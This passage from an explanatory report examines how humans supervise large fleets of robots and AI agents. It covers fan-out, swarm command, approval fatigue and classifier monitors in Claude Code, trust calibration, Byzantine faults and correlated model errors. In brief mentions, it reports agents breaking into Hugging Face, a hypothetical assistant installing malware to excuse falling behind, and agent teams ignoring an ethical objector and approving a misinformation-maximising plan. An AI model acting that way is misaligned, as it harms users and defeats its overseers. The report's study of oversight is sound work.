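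Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds for the operator to notice that they needed help. Waiting to be noticed made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. When the researchers included waiting, the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one operator can control) for the harder sessions fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop was for software that acted unless the operator vetoed it, an approach called management by exception.

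More help from the software sometimes made things worse. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission. Still, even with trained people handling only four drones each, the drones spent far longer waiting for someone to notice them than waiting in a queue.

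### Commands to a whole group

Fan-out applies when a supervisor deals with robots one at a time. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis classify commands by how the supervisor's effort grows as robots are added, much as computer scientists classify algorithms by how their running time grows with input size.

- Constant effort: the supervisor draws an area on a map and tells the group to search it. This takes one action for ten drones or for a thousand.
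- Effort in proportion to the number of robots: the supervisor sets a route for each drone, so twice as many drones mean twice the work. The fan-out formula fits this case, and an employer can cope with more robots by hiring more supervisors.
- Effort that grows faster than the number of robots: two robots push a large box, and the supervisor steers both. A push at one corner turns the box, so the other robot has to correct it, and then the first needs attention again. Sycara and Lewis expect such work to be extremely difficult even with a few robots.

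The fan-out formula does not apply when a supervisor commands a group as a unit, because the supervisor does not interact with each robot separately. A supervisor can tell 1,000 delivery robots to stay out of the city centre with one command, but that command is too general to get one of them past a pram on the kerb. A mistaken command also reaches every robot at once. Swarms are particularly hard to redirect because their designers fix most of their behaviour in advance.

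Coarse control can still be useful. Sycara and Lewis describe an experiment in which 32 people guided a simulated swarm that collected information from random places. They either selected some of the robots and gave them a new rule, or placed virtual beacons that attracted or repelled any robot nearby. An algorithm written for the task beat both methods on open ground, but the people who selected robots did better than the algorithm among walls and obstacles.

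OpenAI's staff also wrote instructions for whole groups of agents in the Navier–Stokes run. If one person had given each of the 10,000 agents 30 seconds of attention once, it would have taken 83 of the 88 hours before the proof appeared.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, in November 2021, let researchers test group commands outdoors. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the commanders of the team led by Raytheon BBN. The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a room with no view of the robots. For each order, software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own path.

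In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview about the study, Adams compares these orders to the plays a quarterback calls in American football. The robots also handled routine needs themselves. For example, a drone with a low battery could request a replacement and fly back.

Two commanders took turns over 12 measured shifts. On the main measurement days, there were 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The display labeled the simulated vehicles as simulated, but they took orders in the same way as the real ones. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale up to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload.

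Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range. They came in bursts of up to four minutes and 15 seconds. On the day important visitors came, the team tried to launch all 91 real vehicles at once. Many blocked each other, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. Launching a prepared plan took little effort. Workload rose when the commander composed new orders, especially when choosing particular vehicles, as Sycara and Lewis's distinction would predict.

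Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but there are several reasons for caution. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for hours every week. On the main days, the total exceeded 100 only when simulated vehicles were counted, and in the largest exercise, with 140 real vehicles, the two commanders shared the work. The job consists largely of watching, but the researchers could not measure visual workload because an eye tracker would not fit under the headset. They used an average from an earlier model instead, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence.

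The commander also had a crew who changed batteries, watched for danger and kept the radio network running. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five separate roles, including an engineer responsible for the swarm's health.

The study mainly measured how hard the commanders worked, not how much they noticed. In one shift with strong winds, drones began to fall while the commander's display was not updating, and the commander could not call the others back until it worked again. The results are good evidence that an expert with a crew can direct roughly 100 robots, but much weaker evidence that one person can keep track of what 100 robots are doing. Adams calls the results a first step, not "a final solution".

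### When many robots ask for help at once

Fan-out is an average, so it can look safe even when the worst hour is not. Suppose the delivery company has ten supervisors for its 1,000 robots, and each robot needs 30 seconds of help every 100 minutes. The supervisors then get ten requests a minute and are busy half the time. This workload seems manageable, since Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

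Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and 500 robots ask for help within the same minute. Their requests amount to 250 minutes of work, so the last robot waits about 25 minutes, even if no other robot asks for help. Over a ten-hour day, those 500 requests add about 8% to the total, so a manager looking at the daily average would hardly notice them.

Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem during a large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Mijares Torres reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025) that cars stopped mid-ride across the city and held up traffic. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation that their choice was safe.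 The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some replies, which added to the congestion.

The confirmation request was a precaution that caused little trouble on an ordinary day. It became a problem because all the cars requested confirmation at the same time for the same reason, a correlated failure of the kind introduced earlier.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. It warned that this is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as independent. In Sycara and Lewis's terms, work that normally grows in proportion to the number of cars had begun to grow faster. A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days may therefore underestimate both the number of requests and the time each one takes.

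Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks regulators should require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could block roads and cut phone links as well as power.

More staff would help, but a company would have to pay them to sit idle on most days. The company could also change the order in which staff answer requests. Sycara and Lewis report that operators recovered more simulated rescue robots when the display listed the quickest repairs first than when it listed requests in order of arrival. When hundreds of robots send the same request, a supervisor might answer them all with one group command, such as "treat every dark signal in the district as a four-way stop." The supervisor's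 effort would then no longer grow with the number of robots, but a wrong answer would affect every junction.

### How closely people check software agents

People often supervise language-model agents by approving individual actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. However, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and about 48% of command-line users had set rules that let almost any command through.

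Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

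A classifier, a separate program that judges each command, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that the classifier let through, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the total blocked to 943.

Anthropic used these results to promote its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, with which people may take more care. Willison, an independent writer on such tools, singled out the study when commenting on the change. Among real-use sessions flagged by the company's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

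Other evidence suggests that people check less with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code found that the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points over time, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

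People can approve fewer of an agent's actions and still supervise it closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. They had moved from checking everything to watching for problems, which may be a sensible use of limited attention. The number of interruptions does not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

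### Supervision by exception or small groups?

Anthropic's answer is to let a program check routine actions and call a person only for exceptions. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) argues that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. Davenport, by contrast, thinks people should keep groups of agents small enough to follow, perhaps fewer than ten.

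The fan-out formula gives Davenport's figure some support. If an agent asks for approval once a minute and a careful reader needs 15 seconds for each request, one person can supervise five agents. If agents instead submit a plan every 40 minutes and each plan takes five minutes to read, the limit is nine. These times are illustrative, but a person who reads everything probably can't supervise many more than ten agents.

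Having only a few agents to supervise doesn't guarantee that a person will pay attention, though. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands in a single coding session, and Cummings and Mitchell's operators lost track of drones when they had four. A limit of ten agents would still reduce the damage an inattentive supervisor could do.

Supervision by exception has a different weakness, because it only works if something recognises the exception. A delivery robot stuck at a kerb can detect that it has stopped moving. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not stuck, so a rule to call for help when stuck would not have stopped them. A separate classifier is better because it does not rely on self-reporting by the agent, but Anthropic's still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test. At that rate, if 1,000 agents each tried one such command, about 110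 commands would get through.

The person who receives the exception may also be badly prepared for it. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when they are bored as well as when they are overworked. A supervisor who has had nothing to do for an hour may need several minutes to understand what a robot is doing and why, and those minutes count as interaction time.

People soon stop reading approval requests, so there is a strong case against requiring approval for every routine action. The case for leaving people out of serious decisions is much weaker, and Anthropic itself still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. It seems reasonable to save human approval for a few actions that are difficult or impossible to undo, so that people can give each request proper attention. But making requests rare may not be enough, because about 83% of the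 testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of single requests, which suggests that people engage more with plans. However, they may have rejected many of those plans over taste, so the figure does not show that they would catch a dangerous one.

The right size for a group also depends on what happens when an agent calls for help and nobody answers. A software agent can often pause until morning and lose only time, unless it has left a change half finished. A drone with 15 minutes of battery has to land somewhere, and a car that stops in a junction blocks the road for everyone else. A delivery company that wants one supervisor for 100 robots therefore needs robots that can reach a safe place on their own and wait there, even when all 100 call at once.

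## Does people's trust match how reliable the agents are?

A supervisor who cannot watch every agent must choose which to leave alone, and that choice depends largely on trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on when people rely on machines appropriately. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

### Relying too much and too little

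People sometimes rely on machines when they shouldn't. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People also reject machines that would have helped them, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See call the first error misuse and the second disuse.

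Trust can be about right on average and still too high in a particular case, such as on the depot's wet ramp. Lee and See therefore want trust to be specific, so that it follows what each part of the system can do at a given time.

Trust also lags behind changes in reliability. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee and Neville Moray found that most of the loss of trust came immediately after a fault, but trust recovered only gradually once the machine was working again. This lag matters more with adaptive agents, because staff may keep their distance for weeks after an update has fixed the robots' brakes.

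In a large group, specific trust is hard because a supervisor has so little evidence about each agent. Suppose 999 of the delivery robots fail on 1% of journeys and one fails on 3%. After 100 journeys each, about 80 of the good robots will have failed at least three times by chance, so nobody could pick out the bad one from its record. A supervisor has to judge each robot partly by how the others behave.

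### Does one faulty device lower trust in the rest?

In Lee and Moray's plant, one of three automatic subsystems sometimes failed. People came to trust that subsystem less, but they kept trusting the other two.

Keller and Rice (2009), in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, found the opposite. Participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges, each with an automated aid that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. An unreliable aid lowered people's trust in a perfect one beside it. There were only two aids, though, so the unreliable one made up half the system.

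In later experiments, the faulty part was a smaller share of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes one experiment with four gauges and another with eight. In the experiment with eight, one aid was right only 70% of the time, and people also lost trust in the other seven. They lost more trust in those seven when the faulty aid gave false alarms than when it missed real faults.

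Rice and colleagues then ran two online surveys. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and 120 others to imagine a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Control groups read the same stories without the fault. People who read about the masks also gave lower trust ratings to the autopilot, the flaps and the landing gear, and those who read about the fuel light similarly trusted other parts of the car less. A general dislike of failing automation predicted who reacted this way, while age, income and education did not.

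The surveys measured what people said about an imaginary trip, which may differ from what they would do. The reaction may also have been more sensible than it looks, because a passenger who sees the oxygen masks fail could wonder how well the airline maintains the rest of the aircraft.

Making the devices easier to tell apart has had mixed results. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews two experiments in which distrust still spread from one device to others. One gave people feedback on every component, and the other used drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes.

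Lopez and colleagues had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, using either one voice assistant for all the rooms or a different one for each. The lights worked perfectly for 12 rounds, but for the next 48, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time. With four assistants, trust in the living room fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale and hardly changed for the other rooms. With one assistant, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to between 63 and 68.

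The researchers consider the four voices a success because students' trust changed only for the room whose reliability changed. But the other three rooms never failed, so the trust of students who heard one voice ended up closer to those rooms' actual reliability. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the automation.

The conditions of the work may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Lopez and colleagues note that distrust has tended to spread in experiments with time pressure, a hard task or a second task at the same time. Only three of the studies they found ran over several days, and those are among the few in which people judged each component separately. An experienced supervisor may therefore tell the robots apart quite well when work is quiet but lump them together in a crisis.

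### Trust in language models and mixed teams

Recent experiments suggest that people also carry their judgements of AI from one task or system to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, and its accuracy differed between the tasks. People who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as implied by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

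People seem especially ready to generalise from one AI's bad behaviour to all AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) ran two experiments with about 700 people each. Participants read about a human or AI assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. When the assistant had a name and participants were asked about AIs or humans in general, the story lowered their moral opinion of AIs but not of humans. The experiments measured moral judgements, so the result may not apply to accidental failures, such as a robot dropping a parcel.

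When a team of humans and AI fails, people may blame the human member. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) examined trust in an expert, an AI and the team they formed, in both medicine and advising. An expert's failure lowered trust in the expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. There was weaker evidence that it lowered trust in the team. If people react the same way when the AI contributed to the mistake, they will keep relying on it too much.

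Agents built on language models can also differ in how widely they distrust teammates after one fails. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how often an agent gave up resources to check a teammate's work, compared with a version of the same model that had no memory. Agents stopped checking teammates with a good record. After one failure, some models resumed checking only the teammate responsible, while others became more cautious towards the whole team. Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and several failures close together did more lasting damage to it than the same number spread out. Agents that checked everything hesitated longer and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust.

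### When distrust should spread

Whether one robot's failure should reduce trust in the others depends on what caused it. If one of 1,000 robots stops because of a loose wheel, the other 999 are as reliable as before, and a supervisor who takes them all off the road is making a mistake. If the fault is in software that all the robots run, the failure is a reason to trust all of them less.

Suppose the company installs new software on its robots, and its engineers think there is a 10% chance that the software misreads wet kerbs. Each robot would fail on 20% of wet journeys if the software has this flaw and on 1% if it doesn't, so the overall chance of failure on a wet journey is about 3%. Robot 12 then fails on its first wet journey, and engineers find nothing wrong with its hardware. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of the flaw rises from 10% to 69%, and the chance that any other robot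 will fail on its next wet journey rises from about 3% to about 14%. The supervisor should therefore trust the whole group much less in the rain after a single failure.

In most of the experiments on gauges and lights, each device had its own reliability, so researchers treat distrust that spreads from one device to another as an error. Agents that share a model are more likely to be similarly reliable, and people may be right to generalise from one to the next. Manoli's participants, however, generalised to AIs of every kind.

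Good records also need careful interpretation. If a thousand robots have each completed a hundred dry journeys, that is strong evidence of how reliable they are on dry pavements, but they could all share a flaw that appears only in the rain.

### What people judge a swarm by

Supervisors of a swarm often cannot see how well the work is going. *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2017) studied people who directed a simulated swarm on a search mission. Participants judged the swarm mainly by its appearance, such as whether the robots were heading the same way and how widely they had spread out, and much less by its results.

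Nam, Li and colleagues' *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* reports the group's next experiment, which tested whether this depended on who was in control. Twenty people with no experience of swarms each supervised 32 simulated robots searching for 100 hidden targets. In some trials the person chose the swarm's direction, in others the software did, and in the rest control could pass between them. Participants rated their trust at least every 30 seconds.

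| Who chose the direction | Targets found | Average trust (−10 to +10) | Correlation between trust and current results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 74 | 5.1 | −0.08 |
| Either | 66 | 4.0 | −0.01 |
| The software | 56 | 2.6 | 0.14 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that trust rose and fell exactly with results, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. So trust during a trial had almost nothing to do with how well the search was going at that moment. It matched results slightly better when people only had to watch, perhaps because they had more attention to spare. Average trust in the three arrangements does follow the number of targets found, but the researchers think it differed because people disliked having no control.

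The evidence that an orderly swarm misleads people is weaker. In one study, where people steered the swarm themselves, they tended to correct it when the robots' headings were more scattered, even though the swarm had found about as many targets at those times as at others. But the headings were only about 6% more varied at those times. In the other study, where control could pass to the software, people instead stepped in when the robots were better aligned. The studies show that people paid attention to the swarm's appearance, but not that an orderly swarm made them trust a failing search.

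Participants relied heavily on the software's assessment of the swarm's performance. When the swarm had found few targets in the previous 15 seconds, the display recommended a change of control. Participants followed 99% of these recommendations and almost never changed control without one.

### Why it can help to leave a swarm alone

The fan-out formula assumes that a robot's work gets worse the longer nobody attends to it. But a swarm's work may improve for a while if its operator does nothing, an effect called neglect benevolence.

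*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) shows how this happens. In its simulation, an operator sent a direction to 40 robots, and each robot misread it by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot then changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. The errors gradually cancelled out, and robots that stayed in contact ended up moving the same way. A new command brought back the errors, and the averaging had to start again.

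The researchers asked 21 people to find 40 targets with this swarm. A target counted only if six robots detected it together, so a scattered swarm could drive past one without finding it. With no communication delay, people gave an average of 28 direction commands and found 19.9 targets. A delay of ten seconds each way cut the commands to 18. The swarm stayed better connected, but it found only 16.7 targets because people were steering by old information. With the same delay and a display that predicted where the robots would be, people gave 19 commands and found 18.9 targets, which was not significantly different from the result without a delay.

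Waiting therefore helped to hold the swarm together, but did not by itself improve results. Operators who let the robots agree on a direction did about as well as those who soon ordered them to keep close together.

The basic idea has firmer support from a mathematical proof. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, in which each robot's next state is a weighted sum of current states and commands, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to intervene. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that they do better when the display shows how close the robots are to agreement.

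Swarms can perform better when operators wait before sending a new command, an effect called neglect benevolence. This makes it risky to judge a swarm by its appearance. A swarm looks most disorderly just after a command, so an operator who distrusts disorder may send another command and make the disorder worse. These findings come from robots that follow simple averaging rules, so they are not evidence that language-model agents also work better when people wait.

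### Which remedies work?

Most proposed remedies give people more information, but its form can change trust more than its content does. Lee and See report that pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. In other work on target detection, more realistic images also made people rely more on the computer's cues. A delivery robot that explains its route with a sharp, annotated street photograph may seem more dependable than one that shows a rough map, even if both use the same planner.

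Showing people how uncertain a system is has worked better. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, a display used brightness to show how reliable each source was, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. In another, pilots divided their attention more sensibly between a tool's predictions of aircraft movements and the raw data when they knew the tool was imperfect. Lee and See also recommend showing how past performance varied with the situation. At the depot, for example, a success rate for wet kerbs would be more useful than one figure for all journeys.

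Showing an agent's goals and plans gives people a chance to object before it acts, although the rate at which people reject Claude Code's plans doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better if people can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

People supervising a large group often have time to read only a summary. The displays of agreement and predicted position helped swarm operators because they showed something about the whole group that was hard to see in its individual members. But a summary can also hide a bad robot. If 999 robots succeed on 99.6% of journeys and one fails every time, the group's average success rate is still 99.5%. Supervisors need a separate list of robots with unusual results, along with results for each software version, so they can see whether failures share a cause.

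Practice also helps. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who took over the monitoring themselves for ten minutes were substantially better at noticing later failures of the automation. Teaching air traffic controllers when a decision aid was reliable also made their trust in it more appropriate. This suggests that supervisors should rehearse both a fault in one robot and a fault in all of them, since responding to one as if it were the other would be a mistake.

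*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes estimating people's trust from their behaviour during a mission and changing what the robots do to keep trust high enough for the team to work. People would still make the decisions that involve value judgements. But a system built to keep trust above some level could do so by reassuring a supervisor who is right to be worried. To avoid this, the system would also need an up-to-date measure of the robots' reliability and would have to lower people's trust when that measure falls.

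## Why can a group fail when each agent passed its tests?

A failure rate that is very low for one agent can make a large group almost certain to fail. Suppose each agent succeeds at its part of a job 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, and the job succeeds only if every agent does. With 1,000 agents, the job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). With 10,000, it succeeds only about once in 22,000 attempts. For a job with 1,000 agents to have a 99% chance of success, each agent could fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts.

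Few jobs fail completely when a single agent fails. If each of the delivery company's 1,000 robots fails on one journey in 1,000, then on an average round 999 parcels reach the right door and one robot is left waiting for a van. How much a small failure rate matters to the group depends on how one agent's failure affects the others.

### When one failed robot holds back the rest

Roboticists have often assumed that swarms tolerate failures by default, since no single robot is essential. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested this with ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The robots had to travel together to an infrared beacon, but each could sense only whether the beacon's light reached it, not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference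 moved the whole swarm towards the beacon. This emergent behaviour needs at least five working robots.

Engineers call this a *k*-out-of-*N* system because it works as long as at least *k* of its *N* parts do. If each robot has probability *q* of still working at a given time, the chance that the swarm works is the sum of C(*N*, *i*) × *q*^*i* × (1 − *q*)^(*N* − *i*) for every *i* from *k* to *N*. For ten robots that each run for an average of eight hours before failing, this chance starts to fall rapidly after about 100 minutes.

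The formula leaves out any harm that a failed robot does to the others. To measure that harm, the researchers disabled robots in different ways and timed how long the swarm took to leave them behind.

| Failure in a swarm of ten | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| A failure that does not slow the swarm (baseline) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
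| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but working signals | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors but working signals | 1,279 seconds (the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs) |

A robot that cannot move but still signals keeps attracting its neighbours, so it holds the swarm back, whereas a robot that has failed completely is just an obstacle.

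A bigger swarm makes this worse. It is wider and moves more slowly, so the time it needs to leave a failed robot behind grows in proportion to its size, by about 88 seconds per robot. Failures also become more frequent. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm survives if no more than 10% of its robots fail during this escape, which gives a swarm of 40 only a 50% chance of working. If the robots last 24 hours instead of eight, the largest swarm with a 90% chance of working grows from 20 robots to 70. Extending the formula to 1,000 of the original robots gives an escape time of about 24 hours, by which point about 95% of them would have failed.

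These figures apply to one algorithm and the worst type of failure, and the experiments used at most ten robots. But one counterexample shows that swarms are not robust by default. The researchers expect similar trouble where robots must cooperate to do the job at all, and less where each robot could do the job alone and extra robots only speed it up.

Deliveries are mostly of the second sort, but the robots still share doorways, chargers and reports. A robot that goes silent affects one parcel, but one that keeps reporting open roads as blocked can misdirect hundreds of others. The stopped Waymo taxis similarly blocked other taxis. Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need active ways to detect and isolate faulty members. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes servicing robots before wear affects the swarm, and reports that this worked at least as well as waiting for faults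 in almost every case.

### How many faulty agents can a group tolerate?

The hardest faults to tolerate are Byzantine faults, in which an agent may behave arbitrarily and may even send different false messages to different agents. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many faulty agents a group can have and still agree on a plan.

Suppose a commander and two lieutenants must all attack or all retreat. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to obey the order to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey the order he heard from the commander. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat,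 so among three generals, a single traitor can prevent the loyal ones from acting together.

More generally, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones. For example, if nine generals could cope with three traitors, then three generals could each play three of the nine and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Four generals can cope with one traitor if the lieutenants tell each other what they heard and go with the majority. This takes nine messages, but the same method takes 156 for seven generals and two traitors.

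Signed messages that nobody can forge remove this limit, because a commander who signs two conflicting orders leaves proof of it. But a signature proves only who sent a message, not that the message is true. If most robots sign false reports about a bridge, the group can agree and still go the wrong way.

The final target of DARPA's DICE programme is to tolerate faults in 33% of agents, which is very close to the limit if the faults are Byzantine. Without signatures, a group of 100,000 agents can tolerate at most 33,333 Byzantine ones, only 333 more than the target. DARPA names Byzantine faults in its 20% target for the second phase, but does not specify the type of fault for the 33% target. That target would be easier to meet if many of the faulty agents just stopped working.

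The theorem shows that a suitable procedure exists, but agents built on language models may not follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In 600 runs with no faulty agents, the groups reached valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16, mostly because groups ran out of time. For the larger of the two models, mentioning that there might be traitors cut success from 75% to 59%.

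In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest agents play a similar game against a varying number of Byzantine ones. In theory, the honest agents could tolerate up to seven, but in one set of ten runs with only two, they agreed just once. When the researchers added a program that removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest, all ten runs ended in agreement.

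The Byzantine agents in that test always pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and subtler ones might have got past it. Both studies also used small models, so their success rates are a poor guide to how the best current models would perform. The improvement from the filter is more informative because it came from a fixed rule in ordinary code, not from asking the agents to be careful.

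### When copies of one model fail together

A protocol that tolerates a limited number of faulty agents is useful only if the actual number is likely to stay below that limit. *SoK* (2026), a study of how agents might trade with each other, points out that Byzantine protocols already allow for faulty agents that coordinate. Shared failures become a problem when they push the number of faulty agents above the limit.

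Suppose each of 1,000 delivery robots is out of action for one hour in every 1,000. If the failures are independent, there will practically never be an hour when more than a third of the robots fail. If the failures all come from a flaw in shared software that appears only on black ice, all 1,000 fail together in one hour out of 1,000, or about once every six weeks. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so records of individual robots' failure rates cannot distinguish them.

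Identical failures help when a job needs every agent to succeed, because they raise the chance of that from 37% to 99.9%. But they also make spare robots useless as backups. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this problem monoculture collapse. It differs from conformity, in which agents persuade each other to accept a mistake, because copies of a model can make the same mistake without communicating.

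Buying models from several companies only partly protects a group from shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

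*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging *n* equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *r* is as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and 1,000 would be equivalent to only 1.3. A thousand people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about five.

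Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote failed when too many of the others shared a misconception.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Correlated failures can happen even if agents never interact. Interaction adds further problems, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides into three types. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate in ways people do not want (collusion).

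In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to groups whose members shared a goal. Both ran the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, a team of AI consultants wrote a business proposal, for example to raise a regional bank's profits. The researchers took these scenarios from cases in which US regulators had acted against real companies. In the other two tasks, a team wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

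The groups did better than single agents on business goals but followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude less closely. People rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from groups. On average, they gave single agents an ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and groups 0.38. Single agents also refused more tasks, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the automatic scores.

The records suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow job, such as projecting costs, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan, whereas a single agent saw the whole plan. When an agent did object, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Review did not reliably help. In one run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced way to rank news then approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

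With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly even alone. So groups do not always behave worse than their members, but an agent that behaves well alone may still behave badly in a group.

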